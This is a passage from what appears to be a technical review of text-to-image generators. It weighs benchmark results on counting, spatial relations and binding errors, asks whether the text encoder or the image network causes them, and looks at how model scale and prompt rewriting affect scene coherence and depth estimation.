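| Qwen-Image | 99.1% | 85.6% | 70.3% | 60.2% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0% | 91.4% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 86.7% |

The best generators in the study almost always drew the right objects, even in strange combinations, which limits how much a bias toward common scenes can explain. They got numbers and positions right much less often. According to Kamath and colleagues, many of the remaining property errors were binding errors, in which the generator gave a property to the wrong object.

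The verbs are "chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over", always between animals, so they provide some evidence about whether generators from 2025 reverse who does what. Gemini's 86.7% suggests that it usually gets the actor right, since a generator that chose at random who chases whom would fail about half of those prompts. But "playing with" has no direction to reverse, and the benchmark doesn't pair each prompt with its reverse. Every verb score is also a multiple of one forty-fifth, so each probably rests on only about 45 judgements. Automatic judging wouldn't easily add reliable ones, since for four of the newer generators, people accepted 65% of the verbs on average, while the automatic judge gave them a score of only 31.

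A picture passes a GenEval 2 prompt only if every atom is right, and the best result was 35.8%, from Qwen-Image with more detailed prompts. Much of the low score comes from this requirement. With the original prompts, Qwen-Image got 82% of atoms right. If errors were independent, it would get every atom right in 55% (0.82³) of three-atom prompts, the shortest, and 30% of six-atom prompts. The actual figures were 58% and 34%. Some longer prompts did clearly worse than predicted, with 10% correct rather than 25% at seven atoms, 4% rather than 17% at nine, and 2% rather than 14% at ten, though the result at eight atoms (20%) matched the prediction. Part of the shortfall probably arises because long prompts contain more counts and relations, which are the hardest atoms.

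Scores from 2026 still leave room for improvement. *UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used further training to raise Qwen-Image-2.1's automatic score on GenEval 2 from 13.3 to 40.4 out of 100. That score gives partial credit, so it isn't directly comparable with the 35.8% from human judges. Benchmark makers have meanwhile moved to harder prompts, as in *GenOlympiad*.

### Which errors are failures of the scene?

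A simple test is to hide the prompt and ask whether the picture could show a real scene. Kamath and colleagues made a similar distinction in their study of GenEval, asking annotators whether a picture matched its prompt and, separately, whether its objects were well formed.

| Error | Does the scene contradict itself? | Does it contradict the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars instead of five | No | Yes |
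| Dog on the wrong side of the teddy bear | No | Yes |
| Colours of the dog and the cat exchanged | No | Yes |
| Cat chasing the mouse instead of the reverse | No | Yes |
| Teddy bear without the dog | No | Yes |
| Dog and teddy bear fused into one creature | Yes | Yes |
| Trousers with three legs | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Two chairs with shadows from different lamps | Yes | Not necessarily |

Nearly all the errors that these benchmarks measure belong to the first five rows. They don't count against the claim that a generator computes a depth map or a layout and uses it to draw, because a network can draw from a coherent internal plan that contains three cars when the prompt specified five. High benchmark scores don't support that claim either, because a picture with five cars passes the counting task even if their shadows point in different directions.

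Yiflach and colleagues mention fused creatures, along with missing objects, as common results of spatial prompts. Fusion differs from the other errors because it is a fault in the scene as well as in following the prompt. A fused dog and teddy bear suggests that the network failed to keep two objects apart, which is the failure one would most expect if it had no separate slot for each object. A benchmark that records only a missing dog omits the fusion, which is more informative.

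Failures to follow the prompt still matter for a richer sense of "world model", such as Kori and Russo's, which includes objects and the relations between them. A generator that represented who is chasing whom as a distinct part of the scene should be able to draw both a tiger chasing a rabbit and a rabbit chasing a tiger. If no instructions can get it to draw the rabbit chasing the tiger, it probably lacks such a representation. If it can draw that scene when it receives the request in a better form, the problem is in translating the words into a scene.

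Rewriting the prompt is enough to prevent many of these errors. Kamath and colleagues had FLUX.1 dev draw the original GenEval prompts and longer versions written by a language model. Human judges accepted 73.1% of the pictures from the short prompts and 95.3% from the long ones. The longer version of "a photo of two backpacks" describes "the first backpack" and then "the second backpack", each with its own colour. This gives every object its own stretch of text, which may partly make up for the missing slots.

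Steering produced a similar improvement without changing the prompt. Yiflach and colleagues trained their classifier to ignore the traces of relation words, then used it to adjust the latent during the first half of the denoising steps so that the attention maps moved towards the requested arrangement. With the generators' weights unchanged, FLUX.1 dev's position score on GenEval rose from 0.20 to 0.61, and Stable Diffusion 2.1's from 0.07 to 0.54. Both could evidently draw many arrangements that they had failed to produce from the words alone. But as with depth guidance, the adjustment may have written the layout into the latent, so the result doesn't show that the network had represented the relation on its own.

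Wu and colleagues' training method supports the same conclusion. A critic model examined the generator's pictures, and its corrections went into a revised prompt. A slowly updated copy of the generator received the revised prompt, and the generator, given only the original prompt, learned to match the copy's denoising steps. Because the training used no corrected pictures as targets, its success suggests that Qwen-Image-2.1 could already draw many of the scenes when the prompt spelled them out.

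None of these methods has fixed all the errors. Even with longer prompts, FLUX got all the atoms right in only 29.5% of its GenEval 2 pictures. Some of the remaining errors may come from an inability to represent seven objects or three linked relations, and others from the wording of the prompts.

Probes could help to show whether a miscount begins in the early layout or in later steps. A researcher could train a probe to read the number of objects early in generation, then apply it to pictures that show three cars when the prompt asked for five. If the early layout contained five cars, the later steps had lost two of them. If it already contained three, the prompt's number had not carried over into the layout, and the error could have arisen in the text encoder, before the image network ran.

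## How much of the failure comes from the text encoder?

A text encoder can make a generator reverse roles or swap colours, because the image network receives the prompt only in encoded form. If the prompt asks for a mouse chasing a cat and the picture shows a cat chasing a mouse, the generator could have a good model of such scenes but a poor encoder. Tests of CLIP from 2022 and 2023 suggested that the encoder was the main cause of these errors. In later experiments, researchers exchanged encoders or removed part of their output, and the results suggest that in newer generators many of the errors arise in the image network.

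### An encoder that adds up words

Suppose an encoder represents each word as a pair of numbers and adds the pairs to represent a prompt. "Mouse" is (1, 0), "cat" is (0, 1), "chasing" is (1, 1) and "a" is (0, 0). "A mouse chasing a cat" then becomes (1, 0) + (1, 1) + (0, 1) = (2, 2), and so does "a cat chasing a mouse". The image network receives the same input for both prompts, so with the same starting noise it draws the same picture. A larger network, or one with a better model of scenes, would still draw the same picture for both.

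If a share q of the pictures drawn from (2, 2) show the mouse chasing, the generator is right q of the time on the first prompt and at most 1 − q of the time on the second, so its average over the pair can't exceed 50%. If a generator reliably averages more than that on reversed pairs, its encoder must have preserved some information about word order. A lower average doesn't show that the encoder lost the order, since the image network may have failed to use it.

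Even the adding encoder keeps both objects and the word "right" from "a dog right of a teddy bear", so a generator could put the two side by side and be correct half the time. Since FLUX.1 dev usually drew both objects, it could have scored about 0.40 on GenEval's position task with such an encoder. Its actual score of 0.22 is too low for lost word order to be the only cause, even allowing for some mistakes by GenEval's judge.

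### How close does CLIP come?

Stable Diffusion v1 uses the text encoder from CLIP, which has one encoder for captions and another for pictures, trained together to give matching captions and pictures similar vectors. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2022) tested whether CLIP could choose between a picture's correct caption and one with two parts swapped, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP was right 62% of the time for swapped attributes, 61% for verbs and 56% for spatial relations, compared with 50% for guessing.

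Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace CLIP's insensitivity to word order to its training, which rewards it for picking out each picture's caption from many others. The other captions rarely contain the same words in a different order, so a list of the words is usually enough. When they shuffled the words in standard tests of this matching, most models lost little accuracy. Adding reordered captions to the training as wrong answers improved performance on relations and attributes. They suggest that CLIP's weakness could explain why generators that use it struggle with relations, a problem Conwell and Ullman had found.

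A wrong choice by CLIP could come from the caption's vector, the picture's vector or the comparison between them. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested these possibilities on scenes of two coloured shapes. CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped only 56% of the time. But a linear probe on the caption's vector alone identified the colour of a given object 100% of the time, compared with 12% for guessing, even for combinations absent from its training data. The caption's vector therefore contained the information about which colour belonged to which shape, but the comparison with the picture failed to use it.

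The probe result needs some caution because a probe still scored 85% on caption vectors from an encoder that Koishigarina and colleagues trained only to register which attributes were present. They also tested only attributes, so their result doesn't show that CLIP encodes relations such as who is chasing whom.

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) also covered relations and numbers in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*. They trained a language model to reconstruct captions from their vectors and counted exact matches. They paired nouns at random, as in "a crab lifting a rhino", so the model couldn't guess who did what from its training data. The table compares a version of CLIP with SBERT, an encoder trained to recognise sentences with similar meanings.

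| Type of caption | CLIP ViT-L/14 | SBERT |
|---|---|---|
| "an orange cat" | 81.8% | 91.8% |
| "a cat and a dog" | 48.4% | 56.0% |
| "a cat chasing a dog" | 37.2% | 48.8% |
| "an orange cat and a brown dog" | 23.6% | 32.8% |
| "a cat to the left of a dog" | 17.8% | 44.8% |
| "two cats" | 3.0% | 37.3% |
| "two cats and four dogs" | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A single vector can hold all the details in most of these captions. An encoder trained for the purpose allowed exact reconstruction 92.9% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for CLIP on captions without numbers or negation. But exact matching counts even small wording errors as failures, such as "three of shrimp" for "three shrimps", where the number is correct. CLIP scored only 33% on captions as simple as "a cat", often because the language model added details. The percentages therefore understate how much the vectors contain, which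 helps explain why they are lower than the perfect probe score for colours.

All three studies examined the single vector that summarises a caption. Their findings are most relevant to systems like DALL-E 2, which Kamath and colleagues list among the models built on single-vector encoders. Stable Diffusion's cross-attention instead uses the whole list of word vectors, which can preserve information that the summary loses.

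### Larger encoders and simpler encodings

Results from Google's image generator Imagen gave researchers an obvious reason to suspect the text encoder. Imagen used T5, a language model trained only on text, and left T5's weights unchanged. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports that enlarging the text encoder improved picture quality and the match with the prompt more than enlarging the U-Net did. Human raters also preferred the version with the largest T5 encoder to a version with CLIP in all 11 categories of DrawBench, a set of 200 difficult prompts, although the two had performed similarly on ordinary captions.

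Imagen also did much better when its image network received the whole list of text vectors rather than a single summary vector. These results show that the encoder mattered a great deal to a U-Net in 2022, but not which errors the better encoder removed. Raters may have preferred the pictures made with it for other reasons.

In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the encoder's output an image network can do without. For each word in a prompt, they averaged the vectors the encoder produces for that word at the same position in unrelated sentences. In "a white box on a black box", the averaged vector for the first "box" identifies the word and its position but contains nothing about "white". They fed these reduced vectors to Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein without retraining the models.

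A model that can read images compared the resulting pictures with ones made from the full vectors. For most generators and sets of prompts, it rated the reduced version at least as good in 65% of cases or more. It rated the full version at least as good in typically 70% to 90% of cases. Human judges found no significant advantage for either version in most comparisons. Results worsened when Spingarn and colleagues also removed the position information. These image networks can evidently infer much of a sentence's structure from its words and their order.

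However, a tie can mean that both pictures are wrong. If FLUX puts the dog on the wrong side of the teddy bear with both kinds of vector, the reduced version counts as equally good. The experiment therefore shows that the encoder's analysis of the sentence adds fairly little for these generators, but it doesn't show that they follow prompts reliably. The reduced vectors also did worse on long, detailed prompts, where they were at least as good in only 42% to 57% of cases.

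Two older U-Net generators failed almost completely with the reduced vectors. The rate was 4% for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Spingarn and colleagues conclude that U-Nets depend on the encoder to analyse the sentence. But DrawBench includes prompts for which context should hardly matter, so a rate near zero suggests that these networks couldn't use averaged vectors at all. A better-controlled comparison on synthetic scenes used the same T5 encoder for both architectures. The rates were 68% for a diffusion transformer and 26% for a U-Net, which supports their conclusion but shows a smaller gap.

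### Training the same image network with different encoders

Replacing the encoder in a trained generator puts the image network at a disadvantage, because it was trained on the old encoder's output. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of spatial relations by training diffusion transformers from scratch with each encoder. The 10,000 training pictures showed two shapes, one red and one blue, on a grey background. A typical caption was "red square is above and to the left of blue circle", and each colour word was left out half the time. The tests covered eight directions.

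One encoder was T5. A second gave each word piece a fixed random vector plus a code for its position, so it supplied no grammar or meaning. A third used random vectors without position codes, and a supplementary experiment used CLIP. The table shows the share of pictures that combined colours and shapes correctly (binding) and the share that arranged the objects correctly (relation). In the last column, the prompt has an extra "the" before the second object.

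| Encoder | Image network | Binding | Relation | Relation with "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Largest | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| CLIP | Largest | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Random vectors with positions | Largest | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Random vectors without positions | Largest | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Random vectors with positions | Smallest | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Wang and colleagues describe the accuracy with T5 and with random vectors as near-perfect, although in these fuller results it is 81% and 84%. Most of the shortfall comes from wrong shapes or colours. The relation scores are nearly as high as the binding scores, which suggests that when the network drew the right objects, it almost always arranged them correctly.

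Random vectors without positions are a real version of the adding encoder, because they give the image network no information about their order. The results match the toy case's predictions almost exactly. The binding score is about half of what the same network achieved with positions, since it could only pick which shape was red by chance. The relation score is half of that again, since the choice of which object the direction applied to was also left to chance.

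The smallest image network failed even with an encoder that preserved every word and its position. The largest did well with the same encoder, so the image network alone can cause a wrong arrangement. CLIP also gave good results, so at least for very simple scenes, its list of vectors contains enough information about relations for an image network to learn to use, even if its summary vector does not.

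The networks solved the task in different ways. With random vectors and positions, the circuit had two stages, each using a cross-attention head. Such a head is one of several units in a layer that match positions in the picture with words. The first head compared each position's code with the relation word. As an illustration, each corner of the picture can be described by two numbers, with top right as (1, 1) and bottom left as (−1, −1). If "right" is (1, 0) and "above" is (0, 1), then "above and to the right" is (1, 1). Multiplying each of the relation's numbers by the corner's matching number and adding the results gives a score of 2 at the top right, 0 at the top left and bottom right, and −2 at the bottom left. The scores form a gradient across the picture that marks where the first object should go.

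The real head produced gradients of this kind from the first denoising step, before any picture had formed. Its output tagged the relevant positions, and a second head, most active several steps later, made those positions attend to the word for the right shape. When Wang and colleagues blocked the first head from attending to relation words, relation accuracy fell from 67% to 33%. Blocking the second head from attending to object words reduced shape accuracy from 90% to 76%, and blocking other heads had little effect in either test. In a further test, position codes and the first head's output were enough to make the second head attend to the word "square" at the tagged positions.

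With T5, hiding the relation word from the image network made little difference because T5 had already mixed the relation into the vectors of other words, especially the word for the second shape. Hiding that word cut the accuracy for shapes, binding and relations by about 50%. The researchers then estimated which part of its vector encoded the relation. When they subtracted the part for "lower left" and added three times the part for "lower right", the objects moved to match and kept their shapes and colours. So T5 encodes the relation, and the image network gets both the relation and the object from a single word's vector.

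This circuit was fragile. Adding "the" before the second object reduced relation accuracy from 81% to 50% with T5 but did not reduce it with random vectors. The extra word shifted the vector for the second shape in directions that affected the image network as a change of relation would. On average, the first object landed 34 pixels too far to the left in a 128-pixel-wide picture. Inverting the sentence order or using a synonym for a colour also caused large drops in accuracy.

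T5 alone doesn't explain this failure. The training captions followed a narrow template without "the", so the image network never had to learn which changes in the vector were irrelevant. A commercial generator trains on far more varied captions. CLIP also mixed the relation into the shape words, yet the network that used it handled "the" well, so mixing information between words doesn't necessarily make a generator fragile.

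Wang and colleagues also examined PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained generator that arranged objects poorly, with more than trivial accuracy on only 8 of 30 pairs. In the best case, "a dog is on the left of a human", most of the information about position came from the relation word and some from the nouns. A few attention heads were strongly associated with direction, but the tests don't establish why the generator failed on most pairs.

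### Comparing captions instead of drawing them

A generator can also act as a classifier, which tests whether its network distinguishes two captions without requiring it to draw either. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, take a picture, add known noise to its latent and have the network estimate that noise once with each caption. The caption that gives the smaller error wins:

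error(caption) = average of ‖noise − estimate(noisy latent, step, caption)‖²

The average runs over 30 noise levels. A picture might show a dog to the left of a teddy bear, and the noise at two positions might be 0.5 and −1.0. With the correct caption, the network estimates 0.4 and −0.9, so the squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With the dog and teddy bear swapped in the caption, it estimates 0.2 and −0.7, and the error is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the classifier picks the correct caption. If the encoder gave both captions the same code, the two errors would be identical and the classifier could do no better than chance.

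Jeong and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3 Medium on 33 tasks from ten benchmarks. Stable Diffusion 3 did better than the other generators and CLIP on tasks about position, but the generators did worse than CLIP on counting. The same text encoders encode the words "left" and "three", so a general failure to pass on the prompt would have harmed both kinds of task.

The counting result also suggests that some of the failure comes from the image network. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0 get their text vectors from versions of CLIP, yet CLIP is better than they are at choosing captions with the right number. Its text encoder must therefore preserve some information about number, which these generators use less well. This isn't conclusive, because the generators read the list of vectors while CLIP uses the summary. Denoising error may also be a poor measure of number, since adding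 a fourth apple changes only a small part of a picture.

A generator can choose the right caption for a picture and still fail to draw what the caption describes. The researchers had the three generators draw GenEval's prompts, and three people checked every picture. Stable Diffusion 3 got the position right in 113 of 400 pictures, and version 1.5 in 6. To classify a finished picture, a generator only has to compare the existing layout with the caption, but to draw one it has to produce the layout from noise. The information in the caption may have too little effect at that stage.

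These generated pictures became a benchmark, *Self-Bench*. Each generator matched captions well to its own correct pictures, and generators that drew a type of prompt more accurately also tended to classify it better (a correlation of 0.77). But Stable Diffusion 3's accuracy fell by 33 to 40 points on colour and spatial tasks when it classified the other two generators' pictures. The encoder can't have caused that drop, because only the pictures had changed. The spatial figure is rough, since the older generators contributed only 25 correct pictures for position.

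The choice of noise levels also mattered. Jeong and colleagues used a small share of each benchmark to learn how much weight to give each level. On a test of binding colours to shapes, this raised Stable Diffusion 3's accuracy from 63% to 98% without any change to its encoders, so the text vectors must already have distinguished the correct caption from the swapped one. In one example, the caption was useful only when the picture was mostly but not entirely noise. With less noise, the caption had no effect on the network's output, and with more, the output matched the caption but no longer preserved the picture.

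### Generating without a text encoder

A more direct control removes the text encoder and gives the network a layout in another form. Bradley's small models received the positions of objects as coordinates or as marks on a grid, and they still failed beyond a certain number of objects, so a generator can miscount even without a text encoder.

FLUX followed a requested layout closely when it received the layout as a depth map. Its image network can place objects much better than its position score suggests, so a large part of the loss must occur between the prompt and the layout. The path between them includes both the encoder and the cross-attention through which the image network reads the encoder's output.

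Supplying the layout still doesn't remove every error. When Okumura and colleagues had Stable Diffusion redraw buildings from outlines that a person had corrected, more than a quarter of the vanishing points were off by over 3 degrees. The text encoder can hardly have caused those errors, because the outlines showed where the edges should go.

Unconditional generators, which take no prompt, are the simplest control. Kamb and Ganguli's unconditional networks drew trousers with three legs. Those networks were small and mostly lacked attention, so their errors show only that a generator can draw an incoherent object without a text encoder being at fault.

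The same comparison is harder to make with a large generator, because prompts usually come with guidance, a method that exaggerates their effect. At each step, the program runs the network with and without the prompt and combines the two noise estimates. Saharia and colleagues write the combination as

combined estimate = w × estimate with prompt + (1 − w) × estimate without prompt

With a guidance weight of w = 9, the value Jeong and colleagues used to make their pictures, estimates of 0.5 with the prompt and 0.4 without it combine to 9 × 0.5 − 8 × 0.4 = 1.3, far outside the range of the two estimates. Saharia and colleagues found that stronger guidance improves the match with the prompt but can make pictures oversaturated and unnatural. A prompted picture could therefore be less coherent than an unprompted one even if the text encoder were perfect. Setting w to 1 switches guidance off and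 makes the comparison fairer.

### Which errors can the encoder explain?

The encoder is a plausible cause of role reversals and swapped attributes, especially in generators that rely on a single summary vector or use an older U-Net. It is a weaker explanation for errors in newer diffusion transformers, which can recover much of a sentence's structure from its words and their order. When these generators still put an object on the wrong side, the more likely cause is that the image network doesn't reliably turn that information into a layout.

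Miscounts are harder to attribute to the encoder. Losing the word order doesn't turn "five cars" into "three cars", and a generator can miscount even when it receives exact coordinates. An encoder could still represent numbers too weakly, as the poor reconstruction of "two cats" suggests for CLIP. The encoder might also contribute to fused creatures if it blends the vectors for "dog" and "teddy bear", but the image network would still have drawn an animal that makes no sense.

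The text encoder can't be the reason two chairs in one room cast shadows as if lit by different lamps. A prompt such as "two chairs in a room" doesn't specify the direction of the light, so the encoder has no such information to lose. The image network has to set a direction and apply it to both chairs. The encoder also can't account for the inconsistent shadows in Farid's DALL-E 2 pictures of three cubes, because even if it had lost the number of cubes, the shadows of whatever cubes appeared should still have agreed.

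A direct test would be to generate street scenes with an empty prompt and apply Farid's shadow test to them. If the errors were as large as those in prompted pictures made without guidance, neither the encoder nor the wording of the prompt could be the cause.

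## Does scaling produce more coherent scenes?

If many errors arise in the image network rather than the text encoder, a larger network trained on more pictures might make fewer of them. But people use "scaling" to mean adding parameters, training on more images, or releasing a new product. A new product may differ from the old one in its training captions, its text encoder and any language model that plans the picture, so a better product is weak evidence about the effect of size.

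One small generator shows how much these other changes can matter. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) reports that its 3.8-billion-parameter model matches and sometimes beats models with more than 6 billion. Training it took about a fifth of the computation needed for Z-Image, another recent generator. The team gives much of the credit to a strong language encoder and to its captions, which GPT-4.1 wrote for 800 million pictures and which average about 109 words each. Imagen's developers likewise found in 2022 that enlarging the text encoder helped more than enlarging the image network.

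Size alone has had uneven effects. GenEval compared three IF generators of different sizes and found that scale helped far more with the colours of objects than with their positions.

### Depth from larger generators

*Modality Forcing for Scalable Spatial Generation* (2026) is the best-controlled study of model size and training data, and it concerns depth. Duisterhof, Ramanan and colleagues trained text-to-image transformers from scratch with 370 million, 800 million and 3.3 billion parameters, varying the amount of pre-training from none to 1.92 billion images. They then trained the models to generate a depth map along with the picture, and tested how accurately they estimated depth. Larger models that had trained on more images produced more accurate depth.

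One method gives the picture and the depth map separate noise levels. If the picture has no noise and the depth map is pure noise, the network estimates depth from the picture. With the levels reversed, it generates a picture that fits the depth map. If both start as pure noise, it generates them together.

The models without pre-training are the most important part of the design because they show how much a network can learn from the depth training alone. Any network can learn something about depth from depth maps, and a larger one may simply learn it better. A lower error after pre-training must therefore come from something the network learned while generating pictures. This answers part of El Banani and colleagues' worry about further training, since the models did learn from the depth maps but had already learned something useful during pre-training.

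The study doesn't show that this knowledge is a model of a scene, because training on another task might have helped as much. Depth can also be read from DINOv2 and DeiT III, which don't generate images. A fair comparison would train a network of the same size on the same images to classify or match them rather than generate them, then add the same depth training. The study also stops at about 3 billion parameters, and Duisterhof and colleagues don't derive a formula for how the error falls with scale.

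The scaling study measures depth estimates, not the coherence of generated pictures. A network could get better at estimating the distance to a real wall without getting better at drawing straight walls.

Another experiment by the same team suggests that a model that estimates depth more accurately isn't always better at generating pictures from a depth map. The team applied its method to FLUX.2-klein-9B, a generator with 9 billion parameters. The resulting model's average depth error over five collections of photographs was 3.2% of the true distance, compared with 7.5% for JointDiT, the best earlier model that generated pictures and depth together. (One of the five collections, ScanNet, also supplied some of the new model's training data.) But when both models had to generate pictures from given depth maps, JointDiT followed the maps more closely, with a depth error of 7.0% compared with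 9.3% for the new model. The models differ in more than their knowledge of depth, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

Duisterhof and colleagues also tested whether it is better to settle the depth or the picture first. They linked the two noise levels by the formula

depth noise = α × picture noise / (1 + (α − 1) × picture noise)

where 1 is pure noise and 0 is a finished result. With α = 4, when the picture is half noise (0.5), the depth map is still at 2/2.5 = 0.8, so the picture is ahead. With α = 1/4, the depth map is at 0.2 and leads instead. Putting the picture first gave depth maps that agreed better with the finished picture, as judged by a separate depth estimator.

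Generating depth first did not work better, although one might expect it to if the generator draws from an internal plan of distances. This doesn't rule out such a plan, because the experiment concerns the depth map the model outputs, and the activations could already contain depth while the picture is forming. The researchers suggest that image latents may be easier to denoise than raw depth values.

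### Specialist depth from a general generator

Cañada and Garabito (2026) make a stronger claim for scale in *Iris-Z*. They trained FLUX.2 generators to produce pictures and depth together, in three runs of increasing scale. The errors below are averages over five benchmarks, as percentages of the true distance.

| Starting generator | What they trained | Different training pictures | Depth error |
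|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 klein, 9 billion parameters | A small set of added weights | 0.2 million | 3.83 |
| FLUX.2 klein, 9 billion parameters | The whole transformer | 3.8 million | 3.11 |
| FLUX.2 dev, 32 billion parameters | The whole transformer | 3.6 million | 2.92 |

MoGe-3, a leading model specialized for depth estimation, scored 3.12 on the same test. A general image generator can evidently match or beat such a model without any layers designed for depth.

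The order of the results fits Cañada and Garabito's claim, but the runs don't isolate the effect of the number of parameters. Most of the improvement (0.72 of 0.91) came between the first two runs, which differ in both the amount of data and the number of weights trained. For the last run, they used a different generator with a different text encoder and also changed how the depth maps encode sky.

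The generated pictures didn't improve along with the depth. After the depth training, the larger model's score from a program that predicts human preferences fell from 26.7 to 24.3, while its prompt-matching score hardly changed. Neither score measures perspective or shadows, so the geometry could have improved unnoticed. Lee and colleagues had found that joint generation made crowded scenes look more physically plausible, but the *Iris-Z* experiments showed no sign of this.

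### An exam made of failures

*GenOlympiad* tests the pictures themselves, including those made by the newest products. Its 801 prompts average 199 words, and each contains at least one condition that is easy to check but hard to meet. One prompt requires 23 dice that add up to 131, and another requires a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun.

The benchmark's prompts fall into nine groups, called axes: legible text, scenes that contradict common sense, symbols such as sheet music, knowledge of the world, physical consistency, exact quantities, spatial and 3D reasoning, calculations the generator must do itself, and consistency between distant parts of a picture.

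The judge, a version of Google's Gemini model, first answers easy questions, such as whether the picture shows many dice. A picture that fails any easy question scores zero. For most hard questions, the judge must then mark its evidence on the picture. It draws a box around each die, for example, checks every box and reads the number shown. An ordinary program counts the boxes and adds the numbers.

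The strict score is the percentage of pictures that meet every hard condition, while the relaxed score gives partial credit. As in GenEval 2, scores are lower when a picture must meet every condition.

On 117 hard questions, marking the evidence raised the judge's agreement with the majority of human annotators to 91.5%, from 68.4% when it answered directly. Over all 365 questions in the check, the judge failed 13 answers that people passed and passed 4 that people failed, so its mistakes probably lower the scores slightly.

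The best image generator, Nano Banana Pro, had a strict score of 23.9 and a relaxed score of 40.0. These figures don't measure how often its ordinary pictures are wrong, because the benchmark, which began with about 1,600 ideas, includes only tasks that caused enough failures when tried on five recent generators. Among the rejected prompts, GPT-Image-2 correctly drew eight objects with eight specified relations, including a green ball above a yellow box and a pink eraser inside a white bowl, and a desk whose only light came from a lamp hidden behind a laptop. These trials were informal, but they show that the benchmark leaves out some difficult scenes because a current product can draw them.

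### Four releases of one product

OpenAI's GPT-Image models allow a comparison across releases. The table gives strict scores.

| Release | Overall | Spatial and 3D | Physical consistency | Distant parts consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 18.4 | 8.1 | 9.8 |

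The overall score nearly tripled, and the spatial score rose most. GPT-Image-2.5 scores higher than Nano Banana Pro on the spatial axis (18.4 against 11.2) but well below it overall. Progress has been uneven across the nine axes, which a single overall score does not show.

Some of the differences between releases may come from how the prompts were chosen. GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2 were among the five generators used to find hard tasks, which probably lowered their scores. The hand-written examples that guided the search were also typical failures of GPT-Image-2, so the improvement from GPT-Image-2 to GPT-Image-2.5 may look larger than it should. The overall rise is probably real, because the first release was not used in the selection and still scored lowest. Scores on single axes, however, can vary by chance. In a second run, GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.2 overall, but its score for symbols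 fell from 20.5 to 13.5.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed the sizes of these models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale. Later releases don't always do better. Google's Nano Banana 2 came out after Nano Banana Pro but scored about half as much (12.4), although it was among the five generators used to select the prompts.

Generators of known size show almost no effect of size on this benchmark.

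| Generator | Parameters | Strict | Relaxed | Relaxed, spatial and 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sana | 0.6 billion | 1.2 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Sana | 1.6 billion | 1.4 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Sana | 4.8 billion | 1.0 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| FLUX.2 klein | 4 billion | 2.9 | 8.9 | 12.4 |
| FLUX.2 klein | 9 billion | 2.9 | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 32 billion | 3.5 | 10.3 | 12.8 |

This is poor evidence against scaling, because nearly all these models fail nearly all the tasks, and their scores are too close to zero to show which have improved. The benchmark also excludes pictures in which the judge can't mark its evidence, which happens more often with weaker generators. If this happens because the pictures are muddled, the exclusions raise the weaker models' scores and hide some of the difference between weaker and stronger models.

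### Rewriting the prompt and drawing with code

Two further experiments show how much a language model can contribute. In one, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote each prompt before GPT-Image-2.5 drew the picture. In the other, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra each wrote a program that drew the picture without an image network. The table gives strict scores.

| Axis | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, code | GPT-6 Astra, code |
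|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 30.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.4 |
| Against common sense | 23.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 | 38.4 |
| Symbols | 20.5 | 30.4 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| World knowledge | 6.8 | 17.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| Physical consistency | 8.1 | 25.0 | 27.7 | 25.6 |
| Quantities | 13.2 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 40.8 |
| Spatial and 3D | 18.4 | 12.5 | 28.2 | 26.7 |
| Calculation | 6.5 | 55.8 | 53.3 | 58.4 |
| Distant parts consistent | 9.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
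| Overall | 14.9 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 40.5 |

With the same image generator, rewriting the prompts raised the overall score by 18.1 points, nearly twice the gain from the first GPT-Image release to the latest. A company could therefore greatly improve its score on this benchmark by adding a better prompt rewriter, without enlarging the image network. The choice of rewriter matters, since PromptEnhancer-32B, a model built for this task, left the score almost unchanged at 15.1.

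A task the makers rejected as too easy shows how rewriting can help. Water runs into one cup at 3 millilitres a second and into another at 10, and the picture has to show both cups after 8 seconds. A language model can calculate that they hold 24 and 80 millilitres and prompt the generator to draw one cup about a quarter full and the other four-fifths full, so the generator needs no arithmetic. The makers tried to exclude such tasks, but the calculation score jumped from 6.5 to 55.8, which suggests that many remained.

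On the spatial axis, rewriting didn't help. The score fell from 18.4 to 12.5, but that is a difference of only about five pictures, and the relaxed score barely changed (34.6 before, 34.3 after). This is too little to conclude that rewriting did harm. The axis includes tasks such as drawing a scene in three-point perspective or unfolding a solid into a flat diagram. Even a sentence that names three vanishing points can't easily specify where every edge should go.

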